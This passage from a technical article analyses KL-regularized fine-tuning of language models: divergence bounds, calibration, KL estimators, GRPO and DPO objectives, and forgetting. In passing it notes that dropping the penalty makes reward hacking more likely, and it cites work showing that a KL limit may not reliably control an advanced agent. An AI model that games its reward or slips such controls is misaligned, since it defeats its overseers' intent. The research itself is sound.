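The covariance formula requires the exact tilt and knowledge of how f relates to the reward. If a developer knows only the KL divergence of a trained policy, two general inequalities limit how far any property can have moved. Pinsker's inequality applies to any f between 0 and 1:

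|average of f under π − average of f under π_ref| ≤ √(KL(π‖π_ref) / 2)

At 2 nats, the right-hand side reaches 1, the most that such a property could change anyway. Ziegler and colleagues trained their sentiment model to a target of 10 nats, where the inequality gives a useless limit of 2.24. An average of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 200 tokens.

The Donsker-Varadhan inequality is more informative about rare behaviour. For any function g of the output,

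average of g under π ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log(average of exp(g) under π_ref)

Dymetman calls this result the Gibbs variational principle. It bounds the probability of a behaviour if g is a constant t for outputs that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest. With the t that gives the tightest bound, a behaviour with reference probability ε can reach probability a only if the KL divergence between coins with biases a and ε is within the KL limit. The table compares the two inequalities.

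| KL(π‖π_ref), nats | Pinsker's limit on the change in any property | Highest probability for a 1-in-100 behaviour | Highest probability for a 1-in-a-million behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 10 | none | 1 | 0.76 |

If a policy's KL divergence from the reference model is half a nat, a behaviour that appears in one in a million of the reference model's outputs could appear in about 5% of the policy's, by the Donsker-Varadhan inequality. Pinsker's inequality gives a looser limit of half. At 10 nats, the behaviour could appear in three quarters of outputs. Good behaviour can be lost just as easily. If the reference model answers a question correctly 99.9% of the time, a policy that never does can be as little as 6.9 nats away.

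These are worst cases, in which all the KL divergence comes from changing the property in question. An exact tilt uses the divergence to raise reward, and other properties change only as a side effect. In the five-output example, a KL limit of 0.368 nats would allow f to fall from 0.35 to about 0.01, but the tilt lowers it only to 0.23.

The limits also depend on how improbable the reference model makes bad behaviour. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study a reference model that predicts what a trusted agent would do. They prove that a KL limit to such a predictor does not reliably control an advanced reinforcement learning agent, even if the trusted agent itself would be a safe reference. They also fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the result is relevant in practice, although current systems are too weak to show exactly this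 failure.

### Calibration and temperature

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% are correct. Pretrained models are often well calibrated, but the tilt need not preserve this. It multiplies each answer's probability by a function of the reward, which may depend on things other than whether the answer is correct.

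Developers often try to repair calibration by changing the temperature T, raising each probability to the power 1/T and renormalizing. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is also an information projection. It gives the nearest distribution to the original with a chosen entropy, provided that one answer is the most probable.

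Temperature can therefore exactly undo one kind of tilt. If the reward is proportional to the log probability under the reference model, training favours typical answers, and the tilted distribution is the reference distribution raised to a power and renormalized. With a power of 2.5, when there are only two possible answers, one with a probability of 70% rises to 89%, although the model is still right only 70% of the time on such questions. A temperature of 2.5 returns the probability to 70%.

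Most rewards also change which answers rank highest, and adjusting the temperature cannot restore the original order. In the five-output example, the two wrong outputs are the most probable under the reference model and the least probable after the tilt.

An early experiment resembled the case that temperature can repair. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that an RLHF model appeared badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several evaluations. The paper also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature could not repair.

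Changing the temperature has not been enough to restore calibration in newer models. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. They deliberately chose poorly calibrated models. For the three DPO-trained models in the table, they fitted the temperature on one set of multiple-choice questions and also tested it on a new benchmark. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on 3,000 questions from the first set.

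| Model | Error after DPO | With temperature scaling | With fine-tuning | New benchmark, after DPO | New benchmark, with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 12.1% | 6.8% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 13.3% | 11.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 13.2% | 9.9% |

Temperature scaling removed about 40% to 60% of the error on the first set, but only an eighth of Olmo's error on the new benchmark. Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to preference training. In their account, the models learn to put too much probability on the preferred answer of a pair, and so they also put too much on one option of a multiple-choice question, whether or not it is correct.

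Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the test to open-ended questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and the SFT model were both better calibrated than the SFT model after further training with DPO.

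They attribute this to the loss function. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, lowering its confidence would reduce the loss used in pretraining and SFT. Reward-based objectives offer no such incentive. But chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out steps before answering, also worsened the calibration of base models on mathematics. Some of reasoning models' miscalibration may therefore come from writing out steps rather than from fine-tuning.

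Other work suggests further causes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rewording a question accounted for more of the variation in answers from the chat version of Llama 2 than from the base version. Flattening every distribution by the same amount would not make answers to different wordings agree.

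These experiments compare finished models, mostly on questions outside the fine-tuning data, so they cannot show how well training reproduced the tilt on the training prompts. But they show that staying near a calibrated reference model on those prompts is not enough to keep a model calibrated on others.

Temperature has another weakness for long answers because developers apply it to one token at a time, which is not the same as applying it to whole outputs. Mattei and Loureiro give a two-token example in which lowering the temperature can increase the entropy of the whole output, because it concentrates probability on a first token after which two options for the second are almost equally likely.

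### Where token probabilities change

In the tilted distribution, each token's probability changes by the same factor as V does when that token is added, where V is the forecast of exp(λ × reward) described earlier. If every plausible token leads to about the same prospects of reward, none of their probabilities should change much. An exact projection should therefore concentrate its changes where a choice affects success, such as the choice of method in a proof.

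In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) looked for such a pattern in Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained by RLVR. They compared each trained model's next-token probabilities with the base model's at every position in the trained model's answers to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The probabilities were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for the version trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, and at more than 98% for the version trained with the more conservative SimpleRL recipe. A version trained by SFT differed from the base model at many more positions.

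Even where the distributions clearly differed, the trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. Training mostly moved probability between tokens that were already plausible under the base model.

The team then tested whether these few positions mattered. They let the base model write and replaced some of its tokens with SimpleRL's choices where the two models disagreed most. About 38 replacements per answer, fewer than 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, the trained model's level. Conversely, putting 29 of the base model's choices into each of the trained model's answers lowered its accuracy to 8%.

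*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared base and trained models on mathematics problems and found the largest differences per token in the opening words. The trained models favoured a few openings. When the researchers supplied such an opening to the base model Qwen3-14B, further reinforcement learning added little to its accuracy.

The timing of the changes also matters. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not produce the same gain as using a trained model's choices at selected positions. For one pair of models, using those choices raised the base model's success rate on a single attempt from 10.3% to 19.0%, close to the trained model's 19.8%. With many attempts per problem, the base model solved 67.5% of problems with those choices and 61.6% without them, while the trained model solved 61.4%.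 Some of the trained model's other changes may therefore have made it less likely to find rarer solutions.

This pattern is consistent with the projection but does not prove that training performed it. DAPO produced sparse changes without a KL penalty, and a few small updates from any method could leave most tokens unchanged. A stricter test would sample many completions from the reference model after each candidate token, estimate V from the results, and check whether the trained model's probabilities had changed by the predicted ratio.

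Small changes at a few tokens can also add up to a large KL divergence for the whole output. Twenty tokens at half a nat each add up to 10 nats, even if the other thousand are unchanged. A low average KL per token is therefore weak evidence that the answer as a whole is similar.

### Beyond the training prompts

These guarantees apply to each prompt separately, and only to prompts in the training objective. Two policies could match the tilted distribution exactly on every question in a mathematics training set, yet one could translate French as well as the reference model does while the other produces gibberish. Both would have the same average reward and KL penalty on the training set, so the objective does not distinguish between them. Which one a developer gets depends on the network and the training algorithm.

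The theorem also does not constrain a model's internal representations, the patterns of activity from which it computes its probabilities. Different weights can give identical outputs on the training prompts. Fine-tuning could damage features the model needs for translation without changing its answers to the mathematics questions, or it could preserve those features but stop the model from using them on French text. In either case, the KL divergence on the training prompts could be zero.

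## Do training algorithms carry out the projection?

Training algorithms carry out the projection only partly. The theory assumes that training follows the exact gradient of the KL-regularized objective, computed over all possible outputs, until no further gain is possible. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few sampled outputs per prompt, and some popular implementations of the penalty produce the gradient of a different quantity.

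### Estimating the penalty

In a blog post, John Schulman described three ways to estimate KL(π‖π_ref) from samples, known as k1, k2 and k3. Most training code uses k1 or k3. Each takes an output y drawn from the policy and the ratio u = π_ref(y)/π(y):

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ (log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u

k1 is the difference in log probabilities described earlier. It is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though KL cannot. k3 adds u − 1, which averages exactly zero over the policy's outputs, so the average stays correct. The sum is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. k2 is wrong on average but close when the two models are similar.

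Training requires the gradient of the penalty, though, not its value. A developer can put the estimate in the loss, where software differentiates it automatically, or treat it as a fixed number and subtract it from the reward. In the second case, the algorithm makes outputs with a large penalty less probable.

The table shows both options for the earlier two-answer example, in which the reference model gives B a probability of 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.5. The correct KL is 0.51 nats. Its correct slope, the rate at which it grows as B becomes more probable, is 2.20.

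| Estimate | Value if A is drawn | Value if B is drawn | Average value | Average slope, in the loss | Average slope, in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.59 | 1.61 | 0.51 | 0 | 2.20 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.73 | 2.20 | 1.12 |
| k3 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 1.60 | 0.60 |

k1 and k3 both give the right value, but only k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss give the right slope. The reason is that KL(π‖π_ref) depends on the policy in two ways: through the log ratio for each output, and through how often the policy draws that output. Differentiating a sampled estimate captures the first effect and misses the second, because the sample has already been drawn. Subtracting the estimate from the reward captures the second and misses the first.

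For k1, the first effect averages zero, because raising one output's log probability must lower others, and these changes cancel when weighted by the policy's own probabilities. k1 therefore regularizes the policy when it is placed in the reward, but only adds noise when it is placed in the loss. Tang and Munos (2025) showed this in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* and also derived the effect of k3 in the loss. The average slope of k3 comes entirely from the extra u − 1, a term meant only to reduce noise, and equals the slope of KL(π_ref‖π). A program with k3 in its loss can therefore report an accurate estimate of KL(π‖π_ref) while minimizing KL(π_ref‖π).

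In the earlier example, where the policy raises an answer's probability from one in a million to one half, the slope of KL(π‖π_ref) is 13.8, but using k3 in the loss gives a slope of only 2.

k3 in the reward can even point the wrong way. If the policy in the example has cut B from 10% to 1%, a correct penalty pulls it back up, with a slope of −2.4. k3 in the reward has an average slope of +6.7, which pushes B down further. B has become rare, so k3 is large whenever the policy does draw it, and the algorithm responds by making B rarer still.

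### The target that k3 reaches

With k3 in the loss, training has a well-defined optimum when each output is a single choice. Tang and Munos give it as

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − r(y))

where the constant c makes the probabilities add to 1. In the two-answer example with β = 0.1, this policy gives the correct answer B 91% of the time. The tilted distribution for the same β gives it 99.96% of the time.

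Outputs with equal rewards still keep their reference odds, because the formula multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor. With 0/1 rewards, any policy that keeps those odds is a tilted distribution for some λ. Using k3 in the loss therefore changes how far the ideal policy moves from the reference, but the result is still a tilted distribution. The 91% policy, for example, has λ = 4.5 instead of 10. With three or more reward levels, the ideal policy is generally not a tilted distribution, because no single λ makes exp(λr) proportional to 1/(c − r) at every level.

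### Tokens and groups

The usual code computes the penalty one token at a time, but an early token affects the penalty on everything after it. If the policy and the reference model are equally likely to open an answer with "Alternatively", a separate penalty on that token is zero, even if the policy then continues in a way that is very improbable under the reference model. In the exact gradient, each token is penalized for its own log ratio and for those of all later tokens.

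Tang and Munos conclude that a per-token loss gives at best part of the gradient for the whole sequence. With k3, the loss's gradient doesn't match even part of the gradient of any standard divergence between whole outputs, because the preceding text is sampled from the policy while the comparison at each token averages over the reference model.

GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, then makes a further change by dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that with 0/1 rewards and very large groups, this division changes the objective for each prompt from the success rate μ to 2 arcsin √μ. This multiplies the reward's pull on μ by 1/√(μ(1 − μ)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50%, 3.3 at 90% and 10 at 99%.

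A penalty added separately to the loss gets no such boost. For example, with a reference success rate of 50%, β = 1 and an exact KL(π‖π_ref) penalty, the optimum under plain rewards has a success rate of 73%. With normalized rewards and very large groups, the reward gradient exceeds the penalty gradient at every success rate, so the optimum is the filtered model. Finite groups weaken this effect because a group whose answers are all correct provides no reward signal.

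Yao and colleagues explain that putting the penalty in the reward before normalizing does not solve the problem, because the penalty then changes the group's average and standard deviation. They instead compute the usual GRPO score from the checker's rewards, then subtract from each token's score the sum of the log ratios for that token and all later ones. In their main test with a large model, this raised the chance of solving a mathematics problem within 16 attempts, and the policy drifted less than with the usual loss penalty.

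### How much the errors matter

Tang and Munos tested the estimators on a table of 100 possible actions, where they could calculate the exact target. They used four samples per gradient step by default. When they trained only to reduce the KL divergence, using k1 in the loss let the divergence grow, as random drift would. When they added rewards, the policy trained with k3 in the loss settled on the other optimum described above. The correct gradient brought the policy nearer to the tilted distribution, and larger samples brought it nearer still.

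They found much less difference in an ordinary language-model run, in which they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 mathematics problems with β = 0.001. Using k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at each KL divergence as using the correct per-token gradient. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference model that the two divergences were almost equal. In a second experiment, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters, which required the policy to change much more. Using k3 in the loss then barely reduced KL(π‖π_ref), and whole-sequence gradients reduced it faster than per-token ones.

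In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same kind of mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimate and place | Gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | correct on average | stable, best test results |
| k1 in the loss | zero on average | unstable at some values of β |
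| k3 in the reward | biased | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | biased | stable, weaker test results |

One would expect a penalty that pushes rare outputs away to cause the collapse seen with k3 in the reward. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average scores were 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions, in relative terms, with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%.

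Some of k1's advantage may come from a weaker effective penalty, so these gains do not show that the correct gradient is better at every KL divergence. The same β has a different strength in the two methods, as the 91% and 99.96% success rates above illustrate, and Shah and colleagues found that a smaller β improved results with either method. A fairer test would compare runs that ended at the same KL divergence, as Tang and Munos did.

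Yao and colleagues report that training collapsed when they put the penalty in the reward, the placement that worked best for Shah and colleagues. A difference between the algorithms could explain this. Shah and colleagues' method subtracts the average reward of the other samples but does not divide by the standard deviation, so it leaves the objective unchanged.

Readers therefore learn little from a published β unless the paper also gives the estimator, whether it is in the reward or the loss, and the reward normalization. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward in three common training libraries, VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. In OpenRLHF, for instance, a developer must choose k1 and leave the KL loss option off.

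### What DPO fits

DPO avoids these estimators because it never samples from the policy. It treats β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] as the policy's implied reward and adjusts the policy until those rewards predict which output people prefer. The implied reward must equal the true reward up to a constant if the policy can represent any distribution, the comparisons link all the outputs, and preferences follow the assumed statistical model. Solving this equality for π then gives p_λ. In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a synthetic dataset that met such conditions, and DPO converged to the intended target.

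The policies a real network can represent correspond to only some reward functions. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO finds the reward function in this set whose predicted preferences are closest to the true preferences in KL divergence, with each pair of outputs weighted by how often it appears in the data. Changing the mix of comparisons can therefore change the policy, even if people's preferences stay the same.

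They give an example in which DPO lowers the average reward. Three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and start with equal probability, so the average reward is 1. The policy has a single adjustable number θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising the probability of the first response therefore lowers the probability of the second, which has the highest reward.

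Suppose all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, and β is 10. DPO correctly learns that people prefer the first and sets θ to 0.1, which lowers the average reward to 0.97. The policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective within this class has θ near −0.05 and an average reward of 1.02. An unrestricted policy would reach 1.07.

Neither more data of the same kind nor a better optimizer would help. Good coverage by the reference model is not enough either, since the reference model in this example gives every response a probability of one third. If most of the comparisons had been between the first and second responses, θ would have moved in the right direction.

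Missing comparisons cause a separate problem, even for an unrestricted policy. The DPO loss depends on the odds between the two outputs in each pair, so a policy can make both a thousand times less probable without changing the loss. The freed probability can go to outputs that no one compared. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that KL(π‖π_ref) can then be arbitrarily large, because DPO enforces its penalty only on the data. The paper also notes that the usual claim that DPO is equivalent to RLHF requires the implied reward to be accurate on every output, while supervised learning can at best ensure accuracy on outputs like those in the training set.

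Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, which adds variables that can account for the part of the reward the network cannot represent. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. The gain is consistent with their diagnosis, although the experiment does not measure how close either policy came to the KL-regularized optimum.

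### Are trained models on the path of tilts?

As β varies, the ideal policies form a path that starts at the reference model. Any point on it determines the others. If a trained model is exactly p_λ, we can get the tilted distribution for aλ by raising the model's probabilities to the power a, multiplying by the reference probabilities to the power 1 − a, and renormalizing. For example, a = ½ gives the policy for twice the penalty strength.

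Liu and colleagues (2024) used this fact in decoding-time realignment, which mixes the logits of the reference and tuned models to imitate other values of β without retraining. Logits are the scores from which a network computes its token probabilities. Mixing them token by token only approximates the tilt for whole outputs. In the earlier example, the reference model opens a solution by method A 60% of the time, with a 10% success rate, and by method B 40% of the time, with a 60% success rate. Suppose tuning multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 81. Mixing the two models' logits equally gives method B a probability of 61%, while the exact tilt with half the λ, which multiplies the odds by nine, gives it 68%.

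Good text from a mixed model is weak evidence that the tuned model lies on the path. Comparing the tuned model's average reward with its KL divergence from the base model is a stricter test, because on the path a given average reward fixes the KL divergence. By the Pythagorean identity, any excess over that value on a single prompt equals the model's KL divergence from the tilt with the same average reward. For example, the tilt that raises accuracy from 50% to 90% has a KL divergence of 0.37 nats from the base model. A tuned model that reaches 90% with a divergence of 5 nats is 4.63 nats from that tilt.

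Tang and Munos's mathematics runs fail a weak version of this test. With a larger β, the policy reached the same training reward at a lower KL divergence. If all the runs had been on the path, those with equal rewards would have had equal KL divergences, so at least some of the policies had moved farther from the reference policy than their reward required. This is unsurprising midway through training, but it means a run's position on a plot of reward against KL depends on more than the ideal trade-off.

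Best-of-n sampling stays closer to the path and needs no training. It draws n outputs from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. With 0/1 rewards and ties broken at random, the result is exactly a tilted distribution, because selection changes the share of correct outputs but not their relative probabilities. If the reference model succeeds half the time, best-of-4 is correct unless all four attempts fail, so its success rate is 94%, which corresponds to λ = log 15, or 2.7.

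With finer-grained rewards, the match is usually inexact. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that when no two outputs tie, best-of-n for a single choice equals a tilted distribution only if the density of the reference model's rewards rises exponentially up to a maximum reward and is zero above it.

They also prove that the KL divergence between the two methods, divided by the number of tokens, goes to zero as outputs get longer, although the total divergence can keep growing. Earlier work had shown this for independent tokens. Their proof lets each token depend on a limited stretch of earlier text, but it requires a reward that is a sum of local scores, which excludes a checker that looks only at the final answer. The required n also grows exponentially with length. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token output would need about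 22,000 samples.

### Recipes that weaken or drop the penalty

Developers of reasoning models disagree about whether to use the penalty. DeepSeek-R1 kept the GRPO recipe, with k3 in the loss. According to Shah and colleagues, the DAPO recipe dropped the penalty to let the policy explore farther and to save the memory a second model needs. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also leave it out, and the training library Prime-RL appears to have removed its KL loss.

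Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, describe other methods, from 2025, that reduce β during training or replace KL(π‖π_ref) with KL(π_ref‖π) or another divergence. These changes are usually meant to increase exploration, since the tilt keeps a rare correct solution rare relative to a common one. Lee and colleagues argue that removing the penalty makes reward hacking more likely, and that switching to KL(π_ref‖π) puts probability on outputs that get no reward. They keep the penalty but measure distance from an altered reference distribution, which gives more weight to text where the model is uncertain. The optimum is then a tilt of the altered distribution, so the odds among correct answers no longer match those in the original reference distribution.

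Another option is to periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. If each stage reached its optimum, the tilts would add up, so two stages with λ = 2 would give the same policy as one with λ = 4. Resets therefore remove the limit on total movement but, in this ideal case, keep the policy on the original path.

Experiments by Shah and colleagues suggest that the penalty can be worth using in asynchronous training, where the policy learns from outputs of versions several updates old. Some asynchronous runs without a penalty became unstable, and putting k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilized them. The penalty helps optimization in that setting, whatever its effect on the final target. In a test on predicting what programs do, however, training on fresh samples worked best without a penalty.

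### Does on-policy training project without a penalty?

Without a KL penalty, all policies that give only correct answers earn the same reward, so the training algorithm determines which one results. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that policy-gradient training, which includes PPO and GRPO, selects the correct policy nearest to the starting model.

Their argument begins with a lemma that rejection sampling is an I-projection, which matches the earlier result for the filtered model. They then show that with 0/1 rewards, the average policy-gradient step points in the same direction as a step that reduces KL(q‖π), where q is the current policy without its wrong answers. Training thus seems to alternate between two projections:

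1. Filter the current policy, which projects it onto the set of always-correct distributions (an I-projection).
2. Fit the network to the result, which projects it back onto the model class (an M-projection).

They prove that, under suitable conditions, this process converges to the always-correct policy in the model class with the smallest KL(π‖π₀), where π₀ is the starting model. This is easy to verify for an unrestricted policy and a complete fit, because one round of filtering and fitting produces the filtered model and further rounds change nothing.

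The first difficulty is that the theorem assumes the model class is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Shenfeld and colleagues offer exponential families as an example, but these are generally not convex. For instance, toy networks that write two tokens independently, choosing A or B and then C or D, form an exponential family. Suppose one network chooses A and C with probability 0.9 each, and another chooses them with probability 0.1 each. An equal mixture of the two writes AC 41% of the time. The mixture chooses A half the time and C half the time, but an independent network with those token frequencies would write AC only 25% of the time, so no network in the family can reproduce the mixture.

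The detailed proof drops convexity and instead assumes an exponential family that has full support and contains an always-correct policy. If full support means that every policy in the family gives every output nonzero probability, these two requirements conflict whenever a wrong answer exists. A language model with ordinary token probabilities also gives every output nonzero probability, so it can approach a 100% success rate but never reach it.

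Including the limits of such policies removes the contradiction, but the conclusion can still fail. Suppose BD is the only wrong output in the toy network, and the starting probabilities are 0.4 for B and 0.5 for D. Filtering and refitting once lowers these to 0.25 and 0.375, and repeating the process drives B to zero and D to one sixth. But a policy that never chooses B is always correct however often it chooses D, so the nearest always-correct policy leaves D at 0.5. That policy is 0.51 nats from the starting policy, while the one reached by repeated filtering is 0.75 nats away. Repeated filtering moves the policy farther because D appears in wrong answers as long as B is still in use, so every round lowers both probabilities.

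A gradient step also falls well short of a complete fit, which matters even when the policy is unrestricted. Suppose each output in the earlier five-output example has its own adjustable score, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. An ordinary gradient step then raises the score of each correct output in proportion to its current probability. With a step size of 1, the log odds of output 2 over output 1 rise by 0.06, although both outputs are correct and an exact projection would not change those odds. If this training continues to its limit, it puts all the probability on the correct output that was most probable at the start.

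Natural-gradient methods avoid this problem in the unrestricted case. They measure a step by how much it changes the policy's distribution rather than its weights. When the steps are very small, they raise the log probability of every correct output by the same amount, so the policy moves exactly along the path of tilts. Gopalan and colleagues show that when the penalty is strong, the KL-regularized optimum within a restricted class is about one natural-gradient step from the reference model. Ordinary policy-gradient training of a large network has no such guarantee.

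Sampling imposes another limit. If the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, only about one in 16,000 groups of 64 samples contains a correct answer, and the rest provide no reward signal. The projection exists for such a problem, but the algorithm has almost no chance of finding it.

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not form the kind of family their proof needs, and they use the theorem to explain only a tendency to stay close to the starting model. That tendency is plausible, since training on the policy's own outputs can reinforce only what the policy already produces. In their experiments, reinforcement learning without a penalty ended closer to the starting model than supervised fine-tuning did at the same accuracy. This is a much weaker result than reaching the closest possible policy.

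## Does distance from the reference model predict forgetting?

Among models fine-tuned on the same task, the ones that end farther from the reference model usually forget more. The relation is weaker across tasks, and in a few experiments it was reversed. An exact projection stays as close to the reference model as its average reward allows, so if distance determines forgetting, it should also forget as little as that reward allows.

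### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on three separate tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and choosing calls to software tools. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. For SFT they used the same prompts and took correct answers to the mathematics and chemistry questions from stronger models. They measured forgetting on six public benchmarks of common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

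Training with cautious settings teaches a model little and makes it forget little, so comparing a single reinforcement learning run with a single SFT run would be misleading. The team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best retention at each level of new-task accuracy. As that accuracy improved, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. The drop was steepest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. SFT runs on 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen showed the same trade-off on the chemistry questions.

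*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in four Llama and Qwen models. The tasks were instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the results for the two larger models in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

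| Model and task | SFT, gain on the task | SFT, average loss elsewhere | GRPO, gain on the task | GRPO, average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
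| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a Qwen vision-language model on seven tasks in a row, using either SFT or GRPO. By the end, accuracy had fallen from each task's best level by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, which was not one of the training tasks, SFT lowered the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it slightly.

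The comparison was uneven because the learning rate for SFT was ten times that for reinforcement learning. GRPO also learned less than SFT on some tasks, reaching 41% on questions about pathology images, against 62% for SFT. One of the three reinforcement learning algorithms, ReMax, lost 12 points on MMLU-Pro, so learning from rewards doesn't guarantee retention.

### An empirical law

Finding out what predicts forgetting takes far more training runs than is practical with a language model, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small test called ParityMNIST, which uses images of handwritten digits. The network answers with a digit, and any digit with the same parity as the one shown counts as correct. An image of a 4 has five correct answers, just as a question to a language model may have many. They first trained a small network on this task and on recognizing items of clothing. They then fine-tuned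 it on parity alone and measured how much its accuracy on clothing fell.

In one SFT version, every even digit was labeled 0 and every odd digit 1. In another, even digits were labeled 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. In the original training, each label was chosen at random from the five correct ones. If the network reproduced that distribution exactly, a policy that always answered 0 for an even digit would have a KL(π‖π_ref) of log 5 = 1.61 nats on that digit, and one that split evenly between 0 and 4 would have 0.92 nats. A policy that kept using all five labels could stay close to the reference.

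When the team plotted forgetting against KL(π_ref‖π), measured on the parity images, the runs from every method fell along one curve. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, an R² of 0.96. The two SFT versions differed in how much retention they gave up for a given accuracy, yet both followed this curve. Other measures of change did worse:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π_ref‖π) | 0.96 |
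| KL(π‖π_ref) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The learning rates in these runs varied by a factor of about 300, so almost any measure of how much training changed the network would correlate with forgetting. But KL predicted forgetting better than weight change did, which suggests that it captures more than the size of the update. In the language models, the same kind of curve had an R² of 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute partly to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy.

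The best predictor of forgetting is KL(π_ref‖π), which reverses the arguments of the usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref). It grows quickly when the policy gives very low probability to outputs that the reference model often produces, which may be why it tracks forgetting slightly better. Tang and Munos showed that code that puts the k3 estimate in the loss roughly follows the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), so such code may unintentionally penalize the better predictor.

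For 0/1 rewards, the order of the arguments in the KL divergence doesn't change the ideal policy. KL(π_ref‖π) splits into the same two parts as KL(π‖π_ref), and the part for rearranging probability among equally rewarded outputs is zero for the tilted distribution, so the tilt is the closest policy to π_ref with its success rate in both directions. In the five-output example, KL(π_ref‖π) is 0.511 nats for the tilt with 90% success and 0.535 for the policy that gives the three correct answers equal probability.

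*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) uses this split to argue that a mismatched teacher causes extra forgetting. It assumes that KL and forgetting are linked, and applies that assumption only to policies that are equally successful on the new task.

### Tests on other models and tasks

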